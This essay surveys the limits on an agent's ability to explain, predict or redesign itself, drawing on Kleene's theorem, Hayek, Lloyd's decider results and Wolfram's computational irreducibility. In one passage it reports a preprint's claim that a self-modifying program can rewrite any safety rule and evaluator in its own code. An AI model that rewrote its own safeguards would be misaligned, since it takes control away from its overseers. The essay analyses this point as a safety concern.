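Zhang and colleagues reproduce the proof. For any program u, let D(u) be the program that runs u on u's own text, treats the output as a program, and runs that program. Writing out D(u) always finishes, because it doesn't involve running u. Let v be a program that turns any text u into f(D(u)), and let e be D(v). When e runs, it first runs v on v's own text. This outputs f(D(v)), which is f(e). Then e runs f(e), so the two behave the same way.

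A program can be written to print its own code or to search that code for mistakes. In general, a programmer can always include the step "obtain my own complete code" by storing a description of the program alongside its working parts. An AI that has permission to open its own files doesn't need this trick. So the fact that a system must contain its own description doesn't by itself prevent it from having a complete one.

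### Why a complete record explains so little

The two-line program contains every symbol of itself but not the explanation of why it works, which took a table and several sentences. Similarly, a file of its own network's numbers gives an AI a complete copy of the network but not an explanation of why the network works.

The remaining question from Hayek's argument is therefore whether a shorter account of the agent exists. If an agent's design is regular, with many parts that follow a few rules, a short account of it may easily fit inside the agent. If the design has no such regularity, even a larger observer will find no short account. The observer could store the full record of the design and run it, but so could the agent, given enough time and memory. In either case, the difficulty does not come from the agent studying itself.

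Hayek thought each mental process gets its character from its relations to all the others, so nobody can fully explain one without explaining all of them. This is more true of some designs than others. A programmer can explain a chess program's move generator, for example, without looking at the network that scores positions.

An agent's knowledge of its own momentary state is limited. A program's code can stay fixed while the program runs, but its memory changes at every step, including the memory in which it would record its state. Von Neumann's machine avoids this problem because its tape doesn't change while the machine copies it. An agent can therefore know its design more easily than its exact state, which it would need, for instance, to predict its next decision.

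To redesign itself, an agent would mostly need to understand its own design. It might improve its reasoning methods without predicting individual thoughts, as engineers improve ships without forecasting individual waves. Hayek himself accepts that a mind studying itself can explain the principle on which it works. His argument therefore rules out less of the self-knowledge needed for redesign than his conclusion suggests.

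### Larger successors and older selves

Hayek conceded that a more complex brain, perhaps working on the same general principles as ours, might be able to explain what happens in ours, but explaining that brain fully would take a still more complex one. He also allowed that people might use their knowledge of the principle to build a machine that reproduces the brain's action and predicts what it will do. He compared this to building a calculating machine, whose builders know that its answers to new problems will obey the rules they gave it but don't know those answers beforehand. *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind* attributes to him a stronger claim than he made in 1952, that neither man nor machine can ever predict the human mind.

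In Good's series, where M1 designs M2 and M2 designs M3, each machine might then understand its predecessor but not itself. On Hayek's premise, M1 is also too simple to explain M2 when deciding to build it. M2 can run a copy of M1 on test cases and find out what M1 got wrong, but only after M1 has made that decision.

How much this matters depends on how similar the machines are. If M2 is simply M1 with more memory and faster chips, an explanation of M1's methods also explains M2's, and M2 lacks only the details of its own larger state. If M2 works on new principles, its account of M1 won't cover the parts that make M2 better, which are probably the parts it would most like to improve.

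### Programs that simulate and rewrite themselves

Zhang and colleagues apply Kleene's theorem to machines that improve themselves. Their paper is a July 2026 preprint, so its proofs deserve some caution. They start with a program that obtains its own code and simulates itself for at most a fixed number of steps. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The simulation needs a limit because the theorem covers only procedures that always finish.

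This is a weaker form of self-prediction than it sounds. Simulating T steps one at a time takes at least T steps, and the program also has to fetch its code and report the result. Its own run is therefore longer than the part it simulates, so the simulation stops before reaching the end of that run.

The paper then adds an evaluator, which judges the simulated run, and a modifier, which outputs a changed version of the program. The changed version can do the same to itself, and so on. The paper proves that a starting program of this kind can reach any program text through some finite series of changes. Every part of the working code can be changed, including the part that makes the changes. To replace that part safely, the program stores the new version as inactive data, switches control to it, and then overwrites the old one.

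"Complete" self-modification in this sense is far from skilled self-redesign. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that tries all possible strings, shortest first, until it finds the desired program. Finding a program only 1,000 bits long could take more than 10^300 steps. The theorem shows that nothing in the structure of the code blocks a change, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to find a good one.

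Zhang and colleagues also argue for a converse. A finite system that can make any chosen change to itself must contain a description of itself and some machinery to read it, as von Neumann's machine does. They assume that nobody supplies the system with its own code from outside and that it works out each change itself. The first assumption fails for an AI that can read its own files from a disk. The second excludes random mutation, which they class with machines below von Neumann's threshold. That classification is hard to reconcile with their own account of von Neumann, in which random changes to the tape of a self-reproducing machine can lead to evolution.

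From these results they conjecture that only systems with such an architecture can keep improving themselves without human help. They don't claim to have proved that such a system would get better at anything, and they find no good evidence that current language models meet the formal conditions.

Their theorem about improvement applies Rice's theorem to a score that depends only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs reach the pass mark and others don't, no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it passes. The score ignores speed, so a rewrite that gives the same answers in half the time would not count as an improvement, although such rewrites are valuable and sometimes easy to prove correct.

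The paper avoids the undecidable question by judging a new version only on a limited number of steps, which the agent can check by running it. The trial takes resources, though, and may be too short to reveal everything that matters.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a safety rule in the program's code has no firm protection, because the program can rewrite any part of that code, including the rule and the evaluator that enforces it. They conclude that firm safeguards must sit outside the program, in hardware or human institutions that it can't alter.

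The same reasoning applies to any trait that competition might remove, so self-description doesn't protect such traits, though the limit on how long trials can run might protect them somewhat. If the harm from deleting a trait would appear only after the longest trial an agent can run, a cautious agent has a reason to keep the trait. But a rival that deletes it may do better in the meantime, and the cautious agent may not survive long enough to benefit.

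## A machine that tries to predict its own decision

The self-simulating program of Zhang and colleagues can't simulate its own run to the end, because simulation takes time. Even if computation took no time, a machine would face another obstacle to predicting its own decision whenever the prediction could change the decision.

Suppose a box called the contrarian has a screen, a mechanical arm and two buttons, left and right. At noon the screen has to show which button the arm will press at one minute past, but the arm is wired to press the opposite button from the one shown. The screen can't show a correct forecast, however powerful the computer behind it is.

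The box is deterministic. Suppose its program shows "left" whenever it can't find a true message. An engineer who reads the program can predict days in advance that the screen will show "left" and the arm will press right. The box's own computer can work this out too, and can store "right" in its memory. Only the forecast on the screen has to be wrong, because the arm reacts to the screen.

The failure would be complete if the arm reacted to every place where the box could store a forecast. People are a little like this, because their beliefs about what they will do can affect what they do.

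### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

Izolda Takács traces the modern argument to a 1950 article by the philosopher Karl Popper, who used Gödel's theorem to argue that a machine can't fully predict its own future. Popper imagined asking a computer whether it would later be able to settle a question about the consistency of the information it would then hold. The computer can't know this beforehand. This is a weak argument about behaviour because a programmer can make the computer answer all such questions with an error message, which anyone can predict. Popper also argued that a predictor would have trouble describing its own act of describing, which resembles Hayek's endless series of pictures.

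Donald MacKay gives an everyday example in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* A man is about to choose between porridge and prunes, and an observer with unlimited powers of calculation knows every detail of his brain. The observer writes down "porridge" and shows him the note. Reading it changes the man's brain, so the prediction was based on a state the brain is no longer in. If the observer tries to allow for the effect of the note, he must also allow for the effect of the corrected note, and so on indefinitely.

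MacKay, a British brain researcher, accepted that if the brain is deterministic, an observer who kept quiet could in principle predict the choice exactly. In his 1960 article "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice", he argued that a choice can be free even if physics fully determines it. On his account, an act is voluntary if no prediction of it would stay valid once offered to the person. A sneeze that has gone far enough is not voluntary, because it will happen whatever anyone predicts. This definition of freedom seems too generous, because the contrarian meets it and nobody would hold the contrarian responsible for anything.

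In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven showed that a contrary agent can make a prediction of its choice wrong even if nobody tells it the prediction. If the agent has the same information and skill as the predictor, it can calculate the forecast itself and then do the opposite.

The contrarian shows that some forecasts can't be both true and available to the agent they concern. Greater intelligence doesn't remove that limit, but breaking the connection between forecast and decision might. Takács goes further, concluding that an all-knowing predictor can't exist even as an abstraction, and that scientific determinism contradicts itself. This doesn't follow. The engineer who read the contrarian's program could easily predict the arm because her forecast never reached it. The paradox requires some connection between forecast and decision, and a predictor outside the contrarian's world would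 have none.

### The diagonal argument

The contrarian defeats one screen. A diagonal argument, of the kind Cantor used about infinite collections, extends the idea to every all-purpose forecaster.

Suppose a program called the forecaster reads the text of any button-pressing machine and the message that machine will receive, and always correctly predicts which button it will press. The message can be any text, including the text of a machine. For three machines, A, B and C, the forecaster might produce this table.

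| Machine | Given A's text | Given B's text | Given C's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **left** | right | right |
| B | left | **left** | right |
| C | right | left | **right** |

The bold entries along the diagonal show what each machine does with its own text. We can use the forecaster to build another machine, D. Given a machine's text, D uses the forecaster to predict what that machine does with its own text, then presses the other button. D presses right when given A's text or B's, and left when given C's. D therefore differs from each machine in the table on at least one input, that machine's own text.

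D also has a text, so it can be given its own. It then runs the forecaster to predict what D will do with that text. If the answer is "left", D presses right. If the answer is "right", D presses left. If the forecaster never answers, D never presses anything. In every case, the forecaster fails to predict correctly, as it was supposed to. D needs only the forecaster and a step that reverses its answer, so no such forecaster can exist.

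This is the halting argument with a choice of buttons in place of stopping or looping. A forecaster can avoid the contradiction only by sometimes giving no answer or by being slower than the machines it forecasts.

### Speed

Scriven's contrary agent needs time to calculate the forecast it intends to defy. Good's "Free Will and Speed of Computation" (1971) is one of a group of replies that treat the contest as a race. A predictor who expects the agent to defy a forecast can secretly make a second one, and the agent can allow for that in turn. Whichever side calculates faster is ahead when time runs out. On this view, a machine has a special difficulty predicting its own decision, because it cannot calculate faster than itself.

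The race is a poor answer to the original puzzle, because a predictor who wins by waiting until the arm is already moving has hardly made a prediction. If the rules set the announcement at noon and the press at one minute past, the contrarian needs only enough speed to do the opposite of what was announced. But speed matters a great deal to the diagonal argument, and the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) worked out how in *A Turing test for free will*.

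Lloyd uses "decider" for anything that takes in information, processes it and makes a decision, including dogs and thermostats. He assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the physical processes involved, so his results are meant to cover brains as well as machines. By the diagonal argument, no general procedure can predict for every decider whether it will reach a decision and what that decision will be. A decider that can simulate any decider, including itself, can't answer every question about its own future behaviour.

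As Lloyd acknowledges, this result depends on giving deciders unlimited time. Real decisions have deadlines. If a dog has not decided to flee by a certain moment, it has to fight. So he gives every decider a limit of T steps and counts a failure to answer by the deadline as "no". A procedure can then always determine what a decider will do by running it for T steps.

Lloyd's second result is that any general procedure for finding that answer must sometimes take more than T steps. Suppose the forecaster in the table handles only machines with a T-step deadline and always finishes within T steps. D runs the forecaster once and reverses the result, so D also finishes within about T steps. D then belongs in the table, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

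Suppose D must act by a deadline, and its arm presses left by default. D runs the forecaster on its own case, but the deadline arrives before the forecaster finishes, so the arm presses left. The forecaster, running elsewhere with more time, eventually outputs "left", which is correct. D would have defied this forecast, but the deadline came before D could read it.

This result is based on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem implies that computers can solve more problems when given substantially more time. For example, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about n³ steps on a question n symbols long, but not in about n² steps. Lloyd applies the proof to the problem of predicting what deciders will decide. In the original construction, working out D's reversed answers takes on the order of T² steps, or about a trillion for a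 million-step deadline. Later methods reduced this to around T times the logarithm of T, or some twenty million steps, ignoring constant factors. Predicting the decisions of every decider is harder than making them, but not necessarily much harder.

Lloyd concludes that simulating oneself takes more effort than being oneself, and that this is why people feel free. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (Blum and Blum, 2022) also approaches free will through the fact that computation takes time. But Lloyd's conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem concerns a procedure that has to work for every decider, and it guarantees only that some cases are slow. A machine that counts to a billion and then always presses left is easy to predict without counting. Whether a particular agent's thinking has such shortcuts is a separate question, which computational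 irreducibility addresses more directly.

### What an observer can record about itself

Even an agent without a contrary arm would usually need to know its present state to calculate its next decision. Thomas Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The result covers both classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or partly by chance.

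A finite machine can't fully record its own state, mostly because its memory has fewer possible states than the whole machine. Suppose a machine consists of 10 bits, 4 of which are the memory where it records its observations. The whole machine has 1,024 possible states, but the memory has only 16. Each record must therefore stand for 64 states on average, and the machine can't use its record to tell those states apart.

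More memory doesn't help, because the memory is part of the machine. With 8 bits of memory the machine has 14 bits in total, so 256 records must cover 16,384 states, which is again 64 each. The larger memory has room for an accurate copy of the 6 other bits, but if one of those bits then flips, the memory stays the same. The machine can't tell an accurate record from a stale one without checking the bits again, and the new record can go stale too.

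Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reached a similar conclusion with a diagonal argument. He considers properties of an observer that always have a definite yes-or-no answer, and shows that the observer can't observe all of them perfectly. Perfect observation requires the right answer whatever state the observed system is in, so a broken indicator that always shows "yes" doesn't qualify, even when "yes" is correct.

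This limit applies to a machine's knowledge of itself, so a larger observer outside the machine could still know its full state. The limit also matters less if the machine's states follow a pattern. If the 4 bits of memory always determine the other 6, only 16 states ever occur and 16 records are enough. A forecast also rarely needs every bit. For example, the contrarian's next press depends on one word on its screen, however complicated the rest of the box is.

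### A wider claim about self-models

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024), Fields, Glazebrook and Levin argue for a much broader limit. They model any physical system as exchanging a limited amount of information with its surroundings across a boundary. To interpret that information, the system needs a standard, as someone measuring a table needs a ruler. The standard has to exist physically, and in any interesting case building it takes more bits than the system reads with it.

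Their main theorem follows from this mismatch. A measuring procedure that reads ten bits can't count its own parts if there are more of them than ten bits can describe. The system also can't use one such procedure to determine everything that another does. Adding a supervisor doesn't produce a complete self-model, because the same limit applies to the supervisor. Fields and colleagues conclude that a system's model of itself can only be a rule of thumb, which the system can't in general test against observation.

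They apply this to software that edits itself. In such systems one module usually modifies another, and they argue that the editing module can't fully determine, before or after a change, how the change will affect the other module's behaviour in its own environment. They call these editors tinkerers and compare them to genes, which adjust a cell using only rough information about its state.

This is plausible for large systems but looks too strong as a universal limit on software. Their theorem is about learning what a component does by observing it, and a program that can open its own files doesn't have to infer its design from its behaviour. Fields and colleagues reply that, by Rice's theorem, even having the program doesn't in general reveal what it does, but Rice's theorem again concerns methods that must work for all programs. If the contrarian's controller has eight switches as inputs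 and keeps no memory, another module can copy it, try all 256 combinations and know exactly what it does. A module with eighty switches has more than 10^24 combinations, which is too many to try, so an agent would need to reason about the design instead. An outside engineer would face the same difficulty.

They also allow that a supervising module may use a model of another module to influence it. The theorem rules out a complete self-model learned from observation, but an agent could still have a good deal of useful self-knowledge.

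### Forecasts that come true when published

MacKay's observer had to keep revising his forecast forever, but that doesn't always happen. Two 1954 papers, one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and one by Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it.

Suppose a pollster knows that some of a candidate's supporters stay home when victory looks safe, and that the candidate's share of the vote will be 0.8 minus half of whatever share he publishes. If he publishes 0.8, the candidate gets 0.4. If he publishes 0.4, the candidate gets 0.6. If he keeps using each result as his next forecast, he gets 0.5, 0.55, 0.525 and 0.5375. Each change is half the size of the one before, so the forecasts converge. He can also find the answer in one step by solving f = 0.8 − f/2, which gives f = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533. If he publishes 0.533, the candidate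 gets 0.533.

A forecast that equals the result it produces exists whenever the result changes continuously with the forecast and both lie between 0 and 1. On a graph of result against forecast, the curve can't be below 0 when the forecast is 0 or above 1 when the forecast is 1, so it must somewhere meet the line where the two are equal. This is called a fixed point. Grunberg and Modigliani, and Simon, used a more general theorem of the same kind.

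No prediction shown to the contrarian can be correct, because its reaction jumps from one option to the other. Its screen can show only "left" or "right", and the arm presses whichever button the screen doesn't show. Suppose instead that the screen shows a probability that the arm will press left, and the arm presses left with one minus that probability. A forecast of one half is then correct. But if the arm presses left whenever the forecast is below one half, and right otherwise, its reaction jumps again and no forecast is correct.

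An agent that publicly predicts its own behaviour is therefore more likely to be right if that behaviour changes gradually with its expectations. To find the fixed point, a prediction that stays true once announced, the agent still has to know how its behaviour will respond to the prediction, which is often the hard part. Simon's pollster, for example, has to know how many voters will stay at home in response to a forecast.

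### Copies, rough forecasts and single cases

Suppose a copy of the contrarian runs ten times as fast from the same starting point. It finishes in six seconds what takes the original a minute, so an onlooker can learn the original's press 54 seconds before it happens. Lloyd accepts this possibility, and imagines a computer that simulates a person's brain faster than real time and presents her with her own hard-won decision. His theorem is about the number of steps, so it doesn't rule out faster hardware finishing first.

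But this works only if the original doesn't see the copy's result. If the result appears on the original's screen, the original no longer has the same inputs as the copy, and the arm does the opposite of what the copy predicted. An agent that owned and consulted such a copy would also be a larger agent, made up of the original and the copy, and the copy doesn't predict that larger agent.

It might be impossible to copy a human brain exactly, because quantum mechanics forbids perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has considered whether this limit prevents human decisions from being predicted. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* explains that the limit would matter only if quantum effects operate strongly enough in the brain. If the mind is mostly classical, a computer could predict most of a person's decisions. Ordinary digital software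 lacks this protection because it can be copied exactly.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, ask whether a computer that correctly predicts a person's decision must also contain something corresponding to the person's thoughts. They imagine scanning a cook's apartment overnight, including his brain, and locking the computer that simulates it in a safe. One morning the cook thinks of his late wife and makes a Canadian omelette, as the computer predicted. They conjecture that the computer must usually contain something corresponding to such thoughts, because a computer able to reproduce any process will reproduce most of them by some form of step-by-step simulation. They couldn't prove a precise version of this conjecture. If they are right, an agent's best predictor will often be another instance of the agent.

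Forecasts can also be approximate. Lloyd used to spend a long time studying the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe and felt that anything was possible until he chose. His wife knew from his habits, without any model of his neurons, that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos, as he always did. Lloyd's mathematical discussion allows for imperfect methods of prediction. Each of them must sometimes fail, but better ones can fail less and less often.

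Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that no agent can work out, for every environment, when its own forecasts will stop being reliable. The paper starts from chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles at every step, an initial error of one part in a billion stays below one per cent for about 23 steps, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends this to only about 33. Ganguly then claims that an agent computing how long its own predictions stay accurate would, in general, run into the halting problem and Gödel's theorem.

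The proof is only a sketch, and it links the question to the halting problem without showing the reduction in detail. As with Rice's theorem, the claim is about a single method that works in all environments. For a particular environment whose error growth is known, the paper's formula gives a limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach. An agent could also estimate this limit, without a guarantee, by recording its past forecasts and checking when they tended to go wrong.

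The diagonal argument covers all deciders at once, so it doesn't rule out predicting a particular one. Lloyd notes that an observer may be able to predict some deciders, such as a thermostat, every time, and all deciders some of the time. But even a single agent can be impossible to predict across all inputs. If an AI runs any program it receives and presses left if the program finishes, predicting its response to every possible request would mean solving the halting problem. The point that an agent is only one decider therefore works best for one agent in one situation, or for an agent with a limited range of tasks.

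### What self-redesign needs to predict

A machine that fails to predict itself can still make most changes that only require it to understand its design. To make the contrarian's screen truthful, a redesigner has to know that a wire reverses the message, and then cut that wire. Given the tools, the contrarian's own computer could do this even if it had never shown a true forecast, because it would need to explain only a small part of its own workings.

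For more complicated agents, a redesigner mostly needs to know tendencies. A chess program can test a new search routine by playing 10,000 games with it against the old one. If the new routine wins 55 per cent of them, the program has good evidence that it is better, without predicting individual moves. Similarly, an agent can measure that it spends five per cent of its time on gossip, a trait that competition might remove, without knowing what it will say next. A rival could measure this too. An agent's failure to predict itself therefore does little on its own to protect such traits.

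Tendencies may not be enough for two kinds of redesign. One is a redesign that involves a long sequence of discoveries. Popper pointed out that nobody can predict today what people will learn only tomorrow, since predicting it in full would mean already knowing it. In the same way, an agent working on its first redesign can't write down the details of its tenth if the tenth depends on ideas it hasn't had yet. It has to proceed one version at a time. This doesn't slow it down much, since it could never have had a later design in advance.

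The other is a change after which one wrong act would be disastrous. If a new version does something terrible once in a million decisions, a test of 1,000 independent decisions will miss it about 99.9 per cent of the time. The agent learns almost nothing from an average here, and predicting each act may take as much computation as running the new version. It needs some other reason to trust a successor it can't predict, such as a proof, a device that blocks the dangerous act, or a design in which the act is impossible. For example, the contrarian can't predict which button it will press, but anyone who reads its wiring can prove that it will never press both at once.

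## Rule 30 and processes that cannot be shortened

Lloyd's theorem guarantees that some deciders are slow to predict, but it doesn't identify which ones. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that processes that are slow to predict are common in nature, even among those that follow very simple rules and aren't built to contradict predictions. His standard examples are elementary cellular automata.

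An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. A cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are 256 possible rules. The table writes black as 1 and white as 0.

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
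|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each rule is named after the number its outcomes form in binary, so the outcomes 01011010 give Rule 90. Rule 90 makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Rule 30 makes a cell black if its left neighbour is black and both the cell and its right neighbour are white, or if its left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black.

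Starting from a single black cell, the first five steps look like this, with `#` for black.

```
Step   Rule 90       Rule 30
  0    .....#.....   .....#.....
  1    ....#.#....   ....###....
  2    ...#...#...   ...##..#...
  3    ..#.#.#.#..   ..##.####..
  4    .#.......#.   .##..#...#.
  5    #.#.....#.#   ##.####.###
```

Over many steps, Rule 90 produces nested triangles, while Rule 30 produces a pattern that looks random over most of its area.

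### A shortcut for one rule and none for the other

Rule 90 produces Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it, with the odd numbers coloured black. The fifth step corresponds to 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, which are odd, odd, even, even, odd, odd.

A direct formula gives the colour of each cell. At step t, the cell x places to the right of the centre is black if t + x is even and the binomial coefficient "t choose k" is odd, where k is (t + x)/2. The coefficient may have hundreds of digits, but nobody has to calculate it, because it is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in the binary form of t.

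The step number 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary. For the cell 40 places to the right of the centre at that step, k is 520, or 1000001000. Both 1s in k line up with 1s in the step number, so the cell is black. For the cell 8 places to the right, k is 504, or 0111111000. This k has a 1 in the sixteens place, where the step number has a 0, so the cell is white. Filling in all the rows up to this one would take about a million cell updates.

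Nobody has published a comparable formula for the centre column of Rule 30, which begins black, black, white, black, black, black. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for determining whether the column ever starts repeating, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes an effort at least proportional to n. Even a "yes" to the last question would allow a large saving, because filling in the rows takes about n² updates.

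Some of Rule 30 is easy to predict. After the first step, every row begins black, black, white, and the fourth cell from the left edge changes colour at every step. A short proof from the rule shows this, so we know that row 1,000,000 begins black, black, white, white. Finding the colour of the centre cell in the same row seems to require running the rule.

### What irreducibility means

In the 1980s, Wolfram proposed that some processes can't be shortened, an idea he called computational irreducibility and developed in his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002). He conjectured that most systems with complex behaviour are irreducible, and he based the conjecture largely on computer experiments.

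*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) shows that computational irreducibility is harder to define than it seems. The definition has to concern one program that works for every step n, because for any fixed n a short, fast program can print the answer. It also can't require the program to pass through exactly the same rows as the automaton, because a program that stored every row with its colours swapped would pass through different rows and save no work.

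Zwirn and Delahaye therefore let a program produce stand-ins for rows. A stand-in for a row is any data from which a fixed conversion program can recover the row in much less time than simulating one step of the automaton takes on average. They call an automaton irreducible if every program that can find its nth row for every n must produce stand-ins for all the earlier rows in order.

They then prove that no program can beat the best simulation of an irreducible automaton by more than a constant factor. Any program that finds the nth row produces the stand-ins along the way, by definition, so we can modify it to convert each stand-in into the real row as it appears. The modified program is a full simulation, so it can't be faster than the best one. The conversions add almost nothing to the running time, so the original program can't be significantly faster either.

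The theorem applies to anything that satisfies the definition, but Zwirn and Delahaye had no proven example. Their candidates included Rule 30, Rule 110 and the powers of 2 written in decimal. The last of these fails, which shows that a process can seem to need every step until someone finds a shorter route. Repeated doubling reaches the millionth power of 2 by passing through every earlier power, but 19 squarings and 6 doublings also lead there from 2 and skip nearly all the powers in between. With fast multiplication, this second route takes far fewer steps, so by their own theorem the powers of 2 are not irreducible.

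### What is proved about Rule 110

The strongest results concern Rule 110. Under this rule, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). Cook had proved earlier that the rule is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Questions about its unlimited future are therefore undecidable, by the halting argument.

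Cook's original construction seemed to need exponentially more time than the computation it imitated. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that polynomial time is enough, so predicting Rule 110 is "P-complete", meaning it is among the hardest problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) explains that if someone could predict t steps of Rule 110 in a time that grows only like a power of the logarithm of t, using a reasonable number of parallel processors, the same would be possible for every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think that is false. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* proves a similar result for two simple models of a fluid, so the difficulty isn't limited to coloured cells.

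This is good evidence that Rule 110 has no dramatic shortcut on parallel hardware, but it is weaker than irreducibility. It depends on an unproved assumption, and it leaves open whether an ordinary computer could find row t in about t steps instead of t². It also covers all starting rows together, although some are easy, such as an all-white row, which stays white forever.

A P-complete automaton can be wasteful by design. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes automata that take n² steps, or any higher power of n, to do n steps of useful computation. Predicting them is still P-complete, but anyone who knows the design can skip the extra steps, at least for the starting rows the designer intended.

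*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes too far when it concludes from Rule 110's universality that computing a cell requires simulating every step. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) is more careful and treats Rule 110's irreducibility as still needing a rigorous proof. The case for Rule 30 is even weaker, since it rests mostly on failed attempts to find a shortcut.

### Bigger brains

Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (May 2025) considers what a mind could do with 100 trillion neurons instead of our 100 billion or so. It starts from the claim that the world is full of irreducible processes, and that each still contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", which are regular features that one can predict without running every step. The left edge of Rule 30 is a small example.

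Wolfram thinks brains survive by finding these pockets of reducibility. The concept "rock" covers countless different images, and it is useful because rocks behave alike in ways that don't depend on the details. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, while a neural network can have millions of internal concepts, most of which have no word. A bigger brain could keep track of more concepts and use more pockets, so its model of the world would be more accurate. But it would still meet processes it couldn't shorten, because no finite collection of pockets covers everything. Wolfram thinks the same applies to AI minds.

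This is a universal limit, as defined in the opening section, so it creates no special difficulty for an agent studying itself. If the agent's thinking is irreducible, a larger agent studying it from outside can't shorten that thinking either, though it may have the hardware to run it faster.

Whether thinking is irreducible is a separate question. Wolfram says that most of the brain's low-level activity is irreducible, but he infers this from a hypothesis that almost any system above a low threshold of complexity performs computations as sophisticated as any other system's. He also says that brains and neural networks do something weaker than computation in general, because they turn a large amount of input into a small stream of decisions. Those decisions may therefore be more regular than the activity of the neurons, and an agent would most like to understand itself at the level of its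 decisions. His essay gives no reason to expect that the pockets of reducibility an agent finds will be the ones it needs, or that they won't be.

Wolfram had discussed the subject with Yudkowsky on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk the previous November. Their conversation lasted more than four hours. It reached irreducibility and the limits of intelligence after about seven minutes and later returned to predictability and AI safety, according to the contents list in New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024). New Savanna reports that the two spent much of the time on side issues and found common ground only in the fourth hour. Wolfram said that he had long been used to computers being smarter than he is, and that he considers the universe smarter too.

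The main weakness of irreducibility as a reassurance about superintelligence is that it limits humans as well. Two rival farmers can't forecast the weather a year ahead, but the one with a good ten-day forecast will do better than the one with a three-day forecast. Similarly, an agent that can't foresee everything may still foresee much more than its rivals.

### Leaving out the details

People predict many systems whose details they can't follow. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, where each of about 10^25 molecules follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The room's temperature and pressure are still easy to forecast.

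In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether cellular automata allow the same thing. They used coarse-graining, dividing the row into blocks of N cells and looking for a way to replace each block with a single cell, so that a new rule would govern the new cells. The replacement had to be exact, meaning that running the original rule for N steps and then replacing the blocks had to give the same result as replacing the blocks first and running the new rule for one step.

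Their best example is Rule 146, which looks random. It makes a cell black if the three cells above it are all black, or if only the left or only the right one is black. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black.

This works because, under Rule 146, three consecutive black cells can only come from five consecutive black cells in the row above. A solid stretch of black therefore loses one cell from each end at every step, and no new stretch of three ever forms. A solid stretch of 3,000 black cells will disappear in exactly 1,500 steps, even though the pattern around it looks random.

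The example also shows what a useful self-explanation might look like. If we change one cell in a block that isn't all black, and the block still isn't all black afterwards, the effect on the fine pattern can spread without limit, but what happens to the long black stretches stays the same. Someone who cared only about those stretches could therefore safely make many changes to the row without predicting their other effects.

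Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including rules that look random. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of each that swap left and right, black and white, or both. They didn't know whether these rules have no coarse-graining or whether their computers were too slow to find one.

The number 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts every rule that has some simpler description, even a nearly useless one. Rule 110, for instance, coarse-grains to Rule 0, under which every cell turns white in one step. Rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so that sequence can appear only in the starting row. If we group cells into blocks of five and count a block as black only when it has that sequence, all blocks are white after the first five steps. This prediction about Rule 110 is correct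 for all time, but it tells us very little. *Prediction* overstates the result when it says that Rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable at the right level.

In other cases, the simpler description is still complicated. With blocks of six cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could merge only two of Rule 110's 64 kinds of block without losing anything that matters later. With blocks of eleven, they could eliminate 463 of 2,048. These reductions don't let anyone jump straight to the millionth row.

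Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a faster search to examine every coarse-graining from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. Even at a thousand tries a second, the older method would have needed about 10^27 years for blocks of seven. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six, but none for the 16 rules that had no known coarse-graining. Whether those rules have any was still an open question. They include Rule 30, Wolfram's usual example, so this reply to him has not yet worked for that rule.

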